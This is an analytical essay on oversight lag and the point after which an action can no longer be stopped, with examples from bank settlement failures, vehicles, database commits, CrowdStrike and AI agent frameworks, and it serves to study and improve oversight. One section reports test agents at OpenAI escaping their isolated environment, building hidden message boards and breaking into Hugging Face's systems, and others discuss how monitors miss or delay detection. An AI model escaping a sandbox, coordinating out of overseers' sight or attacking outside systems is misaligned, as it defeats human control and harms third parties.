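Banks had to work out these distinctions after losing money. In a foreign exchange trade, a bank pays out one currency and receives another, often through payment systems that keep different hours. On 26 June 1974, several banks had irrevocably paid German marks to Bankhaus Herstatt, a small bank in Cologne, and expected dollars in New York later that day. The German authorities then withdrew Herstatt's licence and ordered it into liquidation. At 10.30 am New York time, the correspondent bank that made Herstatt's dollar payments there suspended all outgoing payments from its account. The mark payments were already past their commitment point when the dollar payments were stopped, so the other banks risked losing the full amount.

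*Settlement Risk in Foreign Exchange Transactions* (Bank for International Settlements, 1996), a report by the Group of Ten central banks, tells this history and defines when a bank is at risk. The risk begins when the bank can no longer cancel its payment unilaterally and ends when it has received the other currency with finality. Within that span, the report distinguishes a period when the incoming money is not yet due from one when it is due but the bank does not yet know whether it has arrived.

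Suppose agent C's payment buys dollars that are due at minute 30, and the company checks its incoming money at minute 90.

| Status in the BIS scheme | Meaning | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable | The payer can still cancel without anyone's consent | Until minute 5 |
| Irrevocable | The payer cannot cancel; the purchase is not yet due | Minutes 5 to 30 |
| Uncertain | The purchase is due; the payer does not know whether it has arrived | Minutes 30 to 90 |
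| Settled or failed | The payer knows whether it has arrived | From minute 90 |

The money is certainly at risk at minute 20, but at minute 60 it may no longer be, because the dollars may have arrived at minute 30. Checking continuously would remove this uncertain period, but it would not give the company more time to cancel. That would require a later cancellation deadline.

BIS surveyed about 80 banks and found that the irrevocable period typically lasted one to two business days. Many banks then needed another one or two days to find out whether they had received their money. A bank could learn in advance that it would not receive its currency and still have to pay, because the deadline for cancelling its own payment had passed. The supervisory guidelines in BIS's *Foreign exchange risks* (2026) still cover the risk of losing the principal in such a trade.

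The word "unilaterally" matters in this definition because in many countries a payer could still cancel later if the payee or an intermediary agreed. Correspondent banks often offered to try to cancel a payment after their deadline, but didn't promise success. BIS points out that a payee who readily agrees to correct a typing error may refuse during a financial crisis. For the same reason, an overseer should exclude from K any command that depends on the cooperation of someone who gains from refusing.

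Some payments could not be called off even before they were sent. If a correspondent bank's automated system had no way to remove a single instruction, the instruction became irrevocable in practice as soon as the bank received it, even if the bank forwarded it to the payment system much later. Some banks could not hold back instructions they had not yet issued because their internal procedures were too automated or cumbersome. An overseer who assumed that these payments were committed only when they were sent would place the commitment point far too late.

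To show how much depends on such arrangements, BIS compares banks that each make the same $100 million of trades every day. At 11 am on a Friday in New York, a North American bank with the worst practices in the survey has $105 million in irrevocable trades whose purchases are not yet due, while a bank that can cancel until the payment system opens on settlement day has $40 million. The $65 million difference comes entirely from when each bank loses the power to cancel, which is partly a matter of design.

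Two later bank failures show that this power can belong to a party the payer does not control, or to nobody. When the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was closed on 5 July 1991, a firm in London had already paid it sterling and was waiting for dollars in return. BCCI had sent the dollar instruction the day before, but a credit limit kept the payment in a queue in New York until shortly before 4 pm, when BCCI's correspondent bank cancelled it after hearing from the liquidators. BIS notes that the loss would almost certainly not have happened without that credit limit, which was meant to reduce risk inside the American payment system. The limit kept the payment cancellable for longer, which helped those who wanted to stop it but hurt the firm that was owed the money.

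After Barings collapsed in February 1995, a bank tried to cancel a fairly small payment that it had sent on Friday for the following Monday. The clearing system's rules did not allow this, and the receiving bank could not legally reverse the transaction. The sender ended the day owing money to the clearing and eventually agreed to borrow it. If it had refused, the system would have had to unwind the day's payments among all 45 member banks, worth more than 50 billion ECU (the European currency unit), although less than 1% of those payments had anything to do with Barings.

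Courts and other authorities can give orders that banks can't. Authorities froze BCCI's assets in New York State before a dollar payment to a Japanese bank had settled, so the payment did not go through. If a court freezes the recipient's account after settlement, the transfer has still happened, but the recipient can't spend the money, and spending has its own, later commitment point.

### Motion

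A vehicle's commitment point depends on physics. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. The vehicle has not yet hit the wall, but no steering or braking can prevent the collision.

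At low speed, the inevitable collision states are almost the same as the collisions, but the region grows sharply with speed. A vehicle that can only brake needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 8 m/s², that is about 12 metres from 50 km/h and 48 metres from 100 km/h. The faster vehicle therefore passes its commitment point about 48 metres from the wall, while it is still undamaged and on an empty road. A camera that raises the alarm on contact, or even at 20 metres, would be too late to prevent the crash.

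Fraichard and Asama's definition covers everything the robot could do, but an overseer may have fewer options. Suppose a remote operator can only order the vehicle to brake at 4 m/s², while its emergency brake can reach 8 m/s². The operator's commitment point is then about 96 metres from the wall. For the next 48 metres, the vehicle can still prevent the crash with its emergency brake, but the operator can't.

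The definition also accounts for how obstacles move, so another driver who pulls out can put a vehicle into an inevitable collision state even if the vehicle's own behaviour does not change. One software agent can similarly make another's action impossible to call off. If another agent changes the company's bank password at minute 4 and tells nobody, the operator can no longer cancel C's payment, although the bank would accept a cancellation until minute 5.

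Braking is still worthwhile after the vehicle is committed to a collision, because it makes the collision less severe. If the vehicle brakes fully from 40 metres, it hits the wall at about 41 km/h instead of 100. Some robots are built around this idea and are guaranteed to at least be standing still if a collision happens.

### Two-phase commit

Databases add a complication, because the power to stop can depend on a message that has not arrived. In database language, to *commit* a change is to make it permanent. When a change affects several databases, either all of them should commit or none should, and two-phase commit is the standard procedure for this. Suppose a company moves £500 from an account in its London database to one in its Leeds database, under the direction of a third program, the coordinator:

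1. The coordinator asks both databases whether they can make their part of the change.
2. Each database prepares the change, locks the records involved and saves enough information to finish or undo the change even after a crash. Then it votes yes. A database that can't do this votes no and drops the change.
3. If both votes are yes, the coordinator writes "commit" in its permanent log. Otherwise it writes "abort".
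4. The coordinator sends out its decision, and the databases carry it out and release the locks.

Until it votes, either database can abort by itself, since the coordinator needs a yes from both to commit. After voting yes, it no longer can. Suppose London votes yes and then receives no reply. If it aborts, the coordinator may already have sent Leeds the order to commit, and Leeds will add £500 that London never deducted. If London commits, Leeds may have voted no, and £500 will leave one account without reaching the other. London therefore has to keep its records locked until the coordinator's decision arrives.

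London can query Leeds. If Leeds has received the decision, London can follow it. If Leeds has not voted yet, the two can safely abort. But if Leeds has also voted yes and received no decision, neither can determine whether the coordinator recorded "commit" before it stopped responding, or "abort" because a vote arrived too late.

Restarting London's server doesn't help either, because it will read its yes vote from disk and go on waiting. Killing the process, which worked for Summer Yue's agents, would only cause a delay here.

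Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, describe a "window of vulnerability", an interval in which one slow or unreachable process can make the whole procedure wait indefinitely. The commit protocols then in use all seemed to have one. They proved that every commit protocol must have one in an asynchronous system, where messages can take arbitrarily long. Roughly, this is because the other processes can't distinguish a dead process from a very slow one, so any rule for going ahead without it may be wrong. The result holds even if every message eventually arrives and a process can send the same message to all the others in one step. Engineers can make long waits rare, for example with a backup coordinator, but they can't rule them out without some limit on delays.

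The transfer's commitment point thus depends on what the overseer controls. An overseer who controls only the London database can stop the transfer until London votes yes, while one who controls the coordinator can stop it until the coordinator writes "commit" in its log. Between those two events, London can no longer back out, even though the transfer may never happen.

Some database systems also let an administrator force a waiting database to commit or abort. This adds to K, but if the administrator guesses wrong, the £500 ends up in both accounts or in neither.

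### Vetoing a movement

People also have trouble stopping actions they have begun. A slow electrical signal in the brain, the readiness potential, can start more than a second before a spontaneous movement. *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a person can still cancel the movement after this signal begins. Ten participants played against a computer that read their brain activity.

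Each participant sat with a foot near a pedal and could press it at any time after the first two seconds while a light was green. Pressing on green won a point, and pressing after the light turned red lost one. In the first stage, the light turned red at random. The researchers trained a program on the recordings from that stage. In the second and third stages, the program turned the light red when it detected a coming movement. Before the third stage, the researchers told the participants about the prediction and asked them to be unpredictable. Electrodes on the calf recorded when the muscle became active. The table gives the rounded share of trials with each outcome.

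| Outcome | Stage 1: random | Stage 2: prediction | Stage 3: prediction, participants told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed while the light was green | 67% | 32% | 31% |
| Pressed after the light turned red | 1% | 20% | 23% |
| Began to move after red but did not press | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| No visible movement after red | 30% | 34% | 30% |

The timing of the red light mattered much more than participants' attempts to be unpredictable, which made little difference. When participants pressed despite the red light, it had mostly turned red after the calf muscle was already active. When they began to move and then stopped, it had turned red earlier, from about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They hardly ever moved if it had turned red earlier than that.

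This last finding could mean either that participants cancelled early enough or that the program never detected a movement that early. To test this, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues left the light green in 40% of the trials in the last two stages, even when the program predicted a movement. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, so the program could detect movements early. In the trials without visible movement, they also found a second brain signal of preparation when the program had turned the light red, but not when the light had turned red at random. At least some of these trials with a red light from the program were therefore real cancellations and not false alarms.

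In the experiment, the commitment point for starting to move the foot was about 200 milliseconds before muscle activity. The commitment point for pressing the pedal was later, sometimes after the foot had started moving, because a press took about 300 milliseconds from the first muscle activity.

The 200 milliseconds also include the time a person needs to see the red light and react, so the person's own nervous system may be able to stop the movement somewhat later than an outside signal can. Other methods give other values. *Probing for Intentions* reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the action. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* (2024) locates it at a level of force instead of a time. Partly begun movements could still be halted until the force on a sensor fell below a threshold. For an overseer,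 a threshold like this is more useful than an average time, if someone can measure it while the action runs.

### When nobody knows whether it is too late

Participants in the pedal experiment lost the power to stop at different moments, with a gradual transition between red lights that came in time and red lights that came too late. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, an overview that includes this experiment, notes that the point of no return probably varies from trial to trial, and that it may be impossible to tell in a single trial whether it has passed. It therefore warns against letting a machine trigger critical actions from a predicted intention, because the person loses the chance to reconsider.

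*Causal commitment* means that nothing available can prevent the effect any more, as with the vehicle two metres from the wall. *Uncertain commitment* means that nobody who could give the stop command knows whether it would still work. The London database can't safely act alone, and until someone reaches the coordinator, it is uncertain whether anyone can still stop the transfer.

If the bank had no fixed deadline, the operator might not know whether Agent C's payment could still be called off. Suppose the bank sends payments in batches, and the batch with C's payment is equally likely to leave at any moment between minutes 4 and 8. If the stop takes effect at minute 7.5, there is a one in eight chance that the payment is still there. This probability describes only what the operator knows, since the batch has either left or not. Checking the bank's queue might settle the question, but it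 would not bring the payment back if the batch had left.

If an overseer is unsure whether an action can still be called off, whether to try depends on how much harm a failed attempt would do. Asking the bank to cancel has almost no downside, so the operator should try at minute 7.5 even though the request is unlikely to work. When planning, though, the operator should treat the payment as committed from minute 4, because an oversight lag just short enough to meet the latest possible deadline will often be too long. BIS similarly advises banks to measure their risk from the last moment at which cancellation is certain to work, even if their correspondents may be willing to try later.

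An attempt to cancel can also do harm. If the London database aborts without knowing whether the coordinator has decided, it may break the agreement that the procedure exists to protect. With payments, the danger often comes from the next step. Suppose the operator sends a cancellation, the connection drops before the bank replies, and the company assumes that the cancellation worked and pays the supplier by another route. If the batch had already left, the supplier is paid twice.

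## Oversight lag: how late a stop arrives

In the product release, the operator's stop took effect 4.5 minutes after the fault first became observable. The table divides this lag into five parts. The earlier timeline doesn't record when the operator understood the fault or what happened in the last 30 seconds, so the figures for those parts are assumptions.

| Part | What happens | In the release |
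|---|---|---|
| Detection | The alarm system registers the fault and alerts the operator | 60 seconds |
| Interpretation | The operator works out what is wrong | 120 seconds |
| Decision | The operator chooses to stop the release | 60 seconds |
| Delivery | The command travels to the agents | 5 seconds |
| Halting | The agents register the command and stop | 25 seconds |

A better stop button would improve only delivery and halting, which take up 11% of the lag here.

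Interpretation can take far longer than two minutes. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology lab, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a pause button is useless to people who can't tell what the agent has done. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, an overseer would need half an hour just to read it.

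A well-chosen signal can shorten this considerably. A researcher in the lab checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, so a glance at the plot can reveal some mistakes in the earlier steps, but not all. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that doesn't account for this when it moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks right.

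The military strategist John Boyd described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out that almost all the complexity in Boyd's account lies in orienting, which corresponds roughly to interpretation here. They criticise common models of human control for neglecting this step.

### Lag and slack

An action's cancellation slack is the time from when the fault first becomes observable to the action's commitment point. If L is the oversight lag and S the slack, cancelling works only if

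L < S.

In the release, agent A has 9 minutes of slack, from minute 3 to the deletion at minute 12, so a stop with a lag of 4.5 minutes arrives in time. The same stop is too late for agent C, which has only 2 minutes before the bank's deadline at minute 5.

Agent B sends a stream of notices, each of which is committed as soon as it goes out. The number it sends during the lag is its rate multiplied by the lag:

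10 notices per second × 270 seconds = 2,700 notices.

The other 1,800 of its 4,500 notices had gone out before the fault became observable.

A faster stop therefore helps B and C in different ways. Each minute the company cuts from the lag spares 600 customers a false notice. Cutting the lag from 2.1 minutes to 1.9 saves the payment, but cutting it from 4.5 minutes to 3 does not.

The operator could also order a stop as soon as the alarm arrives and investigate afterwards. The stop would then take effect at minute 4.5, half a minute before the bank's deadline, and B would have sent 900 notices during the lag. This rule removes the time spent interpreting the alarm and deciding what to do, but it also halts the release whenever the alarm is false.

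Engineers who protect chemical plants and other hazardous equipment make a similar comparison. In functional safety, the field of automatic protection systems, the *process safety time* is roughly the time between a failure and the dangerous event it would cause if no protection acted. If a reactor would burst ten minutes after losing its cooling, a protection system that needs four minutes to detect the heat, open a valve and lower the pressure is fast enough. By a common rule of thumb, the system should take no more than half the process safety time, which leaves a margin for slow sensors and sticking valves.

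The process safety time starts when the failure occurs, even if nobody can see it yet. For agent A it would be 12 minutes, because the release is faulty from minute 0, but the overseer can't use the first three. Some definitions end it at the dangerous event, while others end it at the last moment when protection can still work, which is close to the commitment point. The choice matters a great deal for agent C, because the company may not run short of money for wages until days after the payment, but the operator has to act by minute 5.

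The rule of thumb is still useful for agents. A lag of 4.5 minutes is exactly half of agent A's slack, so the migration just meets the rule.

### The race between the stop and the action

Real lags vary, because an alarm may reach an operator who is at the screen or one who is asleep. The psychologists Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed a model for this kind of uncertainty in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action* (1984). In the experiments the paper describes, people press a key when they see a signal but try to hold back if a tone follows. The model treats each trial as a race between two independent processes, one that leads to the key press and one that stops it. The process that finishes first determines the outcome.

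The model can be used to estimate how long stopping takes, even though a successful stop leaves no response to time. Suppose half of key presses come within 500 milliseconds of the signal. If the tone comes at 270 milliseconds and people still press the key half the time, stopping must take about 230 milliseconds.

The same reasoning applies to an overseer:

P(cancelled in time) = P(L < S).

Suppose the operator's lag is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 8 minutes, so the average is still 4.5 minutes. The operator now cancels agent C's payment in one case out of seven, when the lag is below 2 minutes. For an action with 6 minutes of slack, the stop comes too late in two cases out of seven, even though the average lag is shorter than 6 minutes. Agent A's migration is still safe, since the lag never reaches 9 minutes.

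A company could measure its lag with drills in which agents run harmless dummy actions and the operator tries to stop them. If the operator cancels 71% of the dummy actions that have 6 minutes of slack, the lag is below 6 minutes about 71% of the time. The company could get this information from logs with less effort, but logs may record when a command went out rather than when it took effect.

Logan and Cowan's assumption that the two processes are independent may not hold for software. If a faulty agent floods a server with requests, a stop command sent through the same server has to wait behind them, so the lag grows when the agent is most active. Commands can be slow on a busy system even without a flood. In *Airlock*'s tests, the slowest 1% of commands to the busiest site took about 2.3 seconds or more.

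### Twenty actions at once

Suppose 20 actions are in flight and the overseer has a 95% chance of cancelling each one in time. If the chances are independent, the chance of cancelling all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

To have a 95% chance of cancelling them all, the overseer would need a 99.7% chance for each.

But one operator often sends a single stop to every agent, so a late stop is late for all of them. In the extreme case, where all 20 actions have the same slack and only the shared lag varies, the overseer cancels either all of them or none.

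| | Independent chances | One shared lag |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 cancelled | 36% | 95% |
| Some cancelled, some not | 64% | 0% |
| None cancelled | Practically never | 5% |
| Average number not cancelled | 1 | 1 |

The average is the same in both cases, so which is worse depends on the harm. The shared lag is much better if each action would publish the same secret password, because one failure is then as bad as 20. It is more dangerous if each action is a payment and the company can afford to lose one but not 20.

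Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose the operator's stop goes out in time in 97% of cases, and each agent then independently has a 98% chance of obeying it. The chance of cancelling any single action is still about 95%, but the chance of cancelling all 20 is 0.97 × 0.98²⁰, or about 65%.

When actions have different slacks but share one lag, a stop cancels all of them only if the lag is shorter than the shortest slack. With a lag of between 1 and 8 minutes, a stop sent to 19 migrations like agent A's and one payment like agent C's has a 14% chance of cancelling everything, the same as its chance of cancelling the payment.

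More agents can also lengthen the lag. If the operator has to stop agents one at a time and each stop takes 15 seconds, the twentieth agent keeps working for 5 minutes after the operator begins.

### Evidence that comes too late

If the first evidence of a fault appears only after the commitment point, the slack is negative, and an overseer who waits for evidence cannot stop the action in time. Any effects that would remain with a lag of zero are due to this problem rather than to slow oversight. In the release, an instant stop at minute 3 would save the old database and the payment and prevent any further notices, but 1,800 customers would already have received a false one.

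The same applies to a single email with a wrong price, if nobody can discover the mistake until the customer replies. To prevent such an email, a company has to check it before sending it or delay sending it.

In other cases the slack is positive but too short for a person to act. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for a human to supervise, so engineers set limits in advance and the system enforces them automatically. They also point out that when language models write code for complex systems, even a person with plenty of time may not understand what a change will do. Watching the agent make the change is then of little use, though tests can still catch some faults.

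An action's slack also depends on where people look for faults. A fault noticed only after release may have been detectable for weeks by a test that nobody ran. Getting the first evidence earlier lengthens the slack, as does moving the commitment point later.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices.

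That is an average of about 109,000 devices per minute. Neither company says how the crashes were spread over the 78 minutes, so it is hard to tell how many an earlier withdrawal would have prevented. At the average rate, a withdrawal after ten minutes would have limited the crashes to about 1.1 million devices.

On any one computer, the fault first became visible when the computer crashed, which was too late to protect it. But the first crashes were also evidence that could be used to protect the machines that had not yet received the file. In this respect, many similar actions are easier to oversee than a single one, provided they don't all happen at once.

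CrowdStrike could have had better evidence before the release. It had a program to check such files, but a bug in the program let the faulty one through. The company also relied on a stress test from March and on four earlier files of the same type that had worked. Loading the new file on a few test machines would presumably have shown the crash. CrowdStrike has since promised to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines. If that group had contained 1% of the affected devices, the release would have exposed about 85,000 in the same 78 minutes.

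Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Some kept crashing before they could receive the correction, so CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) offered a workaround. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows machines online with the company's software was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Recovery took days, whereas the oversight lag was at most 78 minutes.

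### The agents at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Airlock* reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI has published a technical account with a detailed timeline.

| Date | Event |
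|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a test of cyberattack skills, but the test continues |
| 4 July | The agents' activity makes an internal software service unavailable |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
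| 7 July | The cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI stops the test and connects it to the intrusion |

The main problem in June came after detection. By 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in the test were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no detailed reasons for that advice, but says the leaders who handled the outage in July did not realise the significance of the communication between agents, although another team had seen some of it in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise states that the wider implications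 were not yet understood. Interpreting the information and deciding to stop the test took until 20 July, 23 days after the alert.

The halt on 5 July dealt with the damaged service and the weaknesses that OpenAI had found. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet through another weakness at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. This began a second period of lag that lasted 12 days.

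The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI's next relevant alert came about a week later. The agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems triggered it, not the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken even longer to notice.

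OpenAI stopped the active tests within about a day of receiving the alert on 19 July. It believed it had shut down everything that used the same family of models by 23 July, but found and shut down another version on 29 July.

### How long agents run unattended

If a user checks an agent's work only when it stops, a fault can go unnoticed for the rest of the run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long such runs, called turns, last in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

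The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before declining somewhat. These figures are from early 2026 and may understate the longest runs today.

Long turns matter even when they are rare, because they take up a disproportionate share of an agent's working time. Suppose 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes. The long turn is 0.1% of the turns but nearly 6% of the working time, so a fault that occurs at a random moment has about a 6% chance of falling within it. On average, 22.5 minutes of the turn would then remain.

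Anthropic also found that users change how they supervise as they gain experience:

- People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.
- New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

Anthropic interprets the second increase as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent actively. That may be right, though 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 32% supplied missing information or corrections. Either way, the change makes the oversight lag more important, because a user who interrupts an action instead of rejecting it beforehand has to stop it before it finishes.

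Most actions can still be corrected later. In a sample of nearly a million tool uses by agents built on Anthropic's models, irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up only 0.8%, though that is still about 8,000 actions. The percentage is approximate because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not see what its customers' systems did afterwards.

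Two other widely quoted figures measure how long tasks take people, not how long agents run unattended. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI testing organisation METR, states that its time horizons are not how long agents can act on their own. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users gave its coding agent, Codex, a task that would take a person over an hour, but the agent may have finished such a task in a few minutes.

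### What an automated overseer can speed up

A monitoring program can examine each action as it happens and order a stop without waiting for a person. Suppose such a program monitors the product release and issues the stop command 10 seconds after the first sign of the fault. Delivery and halting still take 30 seconds, so the lag falls from 4.5 minutes to 40 seconds. The program cancels agent C's payment, and agent B sends 400 notices during the lag instead of 2,700. Agent B still sends 1,800 notices before the fault becomes observable.

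Delivery and halting now account for three quarters of the lag, so making the monitor faster would do little to shorten it. The program also has to recognise the fault. Manheim and Homewood stress that oversight depends on understanding the system well enough to detect its failures, and that reviewing the same material again does not help a reviewer who lacks this understanding.

The gain is smaller if the program has to consult a person. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes monitors that either halt an agent or refer the problem to a human. OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face incident combine the two. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff who receive an urgent alert should pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take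 as long as the targets allow, the agents keep running for an hour after detection, which is longer than almost any turn in Anthropic's data. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. With that much warning, even an hour's delay would have been acceptable. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the claim is little evidence of how quickly the monitoring would detect unfamiliar misbehaviour.

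False alarms limit how far a company can automate the decision. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are faulty. A monitor that catches 90% of the faulty actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. If a person spends five minutes on each, reviewing them takes about 9 hours a day. Correct alarms have to wait in a queue with the false ones, so the monitor can lengthen the lag it was supposed to shorten. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

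If the monitor instead halts the agent at every alarm, there is no queue, but it makes about 11 unnecessary stops for each useful one. This is worthwhile only if a useful stop prevents more than about 11 times the harm an unnecessary one causes. The monitor could reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but waiting uses up slack.

The best threshold differs between actions. Pausing agent B's notices for ten minutes does very little harm, so a monitor can do it on slight suspicion. Once agent A has deleted the old database, a mistaken stop can do real damage, so the monitor needs much stronger evidence.

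## Stopping one action while its siblings run

If a monitor pauses agent B's notices on slight suspicion, agents A and C keep working, and agent A may delete the old database while the operator is still investigating B.

### When to reconsider a parallel plan

Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan, in *Learning to Take Concurrent Actions*, studied when an agent should make its next decision if it has started several actions of different lengths at once. They compare three rules:

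- *Any*: the agent decides again as soon as one action ends, and interrupts the others.
- *All*: the agent waits until every action has ended.
- *Continue*: the agent decides again as soon as one action ends, but the others keep running and it can only add new actions to them.

Suppose a single planner directs the three agents in the product release, and agent C's payment counts as one action that ends at minute 30.

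| Rule | Next decision | What the planner can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Minute 10, when B finishes | It can halt A with the old database intact, but can't recall C's payment |
| Continue | Minute 10 | It can choose what to start next, but A goes on and deletes the old copy at minute 12 |
| All | Minute 30 | Nothing, since all three actions have ended |

Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan prove that the best plan earns at least as much reward under "any" as under "continue", at least as much under "continue" as under "all", and at least as much under "all" as when taking one action at a time. Under "continue", the planner can choose only combinations that include the actions already running. "Any" also allows combinations that leave some of them out, so its best choice can't be worse.

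The proof assumes that interruptions carry no penalty. In the accompanying experiment, an agent walks through a grid of rooms and must hold two keys at once to open a door. The keys take different times to fetch, and the agent sometimes drops one. It can resume an interrupted walk from where it stands. A half-migrated database may not allow that, so "any" can be a poor rule when interrupting work causes problems. Even in the grid, "any" was only slightly better than "continue", and the agent learned faster with "continue". Under each of the three rules, the agent reached the goal in fewer steps than when it acted sequentially.

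An overseer will usually prefer "any" or "continue" to "all" because they offer more decision points. But all three rules allow a decision only when an action ends, and a fault can become observable at any time. In the release, the fault becomes observable at minute 3, seven minutes before the next action ends. The overseer therefore needs another rule that also triggers a decision when a message arrives from outside.

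Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, offer something similar through approval requests. The agent stops before a sensitive action and waits for a person's answer. The action's siblings may or may not wait too.

### What operators expect from a stop

In *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026, the independent researcher Sajjad Khan sets out what an operator would reasonably expect from the controls in these frameworks. His contract has four clauses:

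| Control | What the operator expects |
|---|---|
| Approval | No gated effect of the run happens between the pause and the decision |
| Rejection | A rejected effect never happens |
| Resumption | Each effect happens at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes |
| Cancellation or timeout | Once the caller sees that the run has stopped, no further effect of the run happens |

A gated effect is one that needs a person's approval. An effect "happens" when the tool can no longer revoke it by itself, such as when the tool hands over an email for delivery. This is the tool's commitment point, and the operator's may be later.

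The frameworks' makers don't formally promise any of this. Khan infers the contract from the names of the controls and the documentation. The documentation for LangGraph, one of the frameworks, describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow pauses, not just one branch. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent software, likewise describes an approval step as pausing the agent.

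*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes that an agent carry on with other tasks while one call waits for approval, so that a single risky operation can't block the whole session. That is a sensible aim, but operators of such a system need to know that a pause doesn't stop everything.

Khan's four clauses only say what must not happen, so a framework that never did anything would satisfy them all. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, add the requirement that approved work gets done. They found frameworks that fail it when actions run in parallel:

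- In Google ADK, an agent proposed two order cancellations at once and a person approved both. When the two approvals arrived in one combined reply, the framework carried out only one cancellation. This happened in all three tasks with all three models they tested. When the approvals arrived separately, both cancellations went through.
- CrewAI has a feature that asks for feedback between the steps of a workflow. After a pause in a parallel section, it failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, though it correctly blocked all 672 rejected ones.

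Failing to carry out an approved action is usually safer than carrying out a rejected one, unless the approved action is itself a stop. Deng and colleagues open with a hypothetical military officer who approves cancelling two strikes. The agent cancels one and asks for approval again while the other remains active.

### The sibling leak

Suppose an agent proposes, in a single step, to refund a customer and email them that the money is on its way. The refund needs approval, so the framework pauses it, but the email's branch keeps running and sends the message. The operator then rejects the refund, and the customer has been promised money that won't come. Khan calls this a *sibling leak*.

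He tested six frameworks for this behaviour with small programs that contain no language model, because it depends on the framework's scheduling. Each program puts an approval request and an effect in parallel branches of the same step. The effect is a log entry, so the log shows whether it happened before the decision on the request.

| Framework and version | What runs in parallel | Does a sibling's effect go through during the pause? | Does resuming repeat an earlier effect? |
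|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Nodes of a graph | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Nodes of a graph, in JavaScript | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Steps triggered by events | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Recipients of messages | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Tools that a model calls in one turn | Yes | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Agents with assigned roles | No approval before a tool runs | Not tested |

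Sibling actions ran ahead of a pending approval in every framework where that was possible. It could not happen with CrewAI's tool review, because that review comes after the tool has run. Deng and colleagues tested a different CrewAI feature. In all six frameworks, some work can also continue after a run is cancelled.

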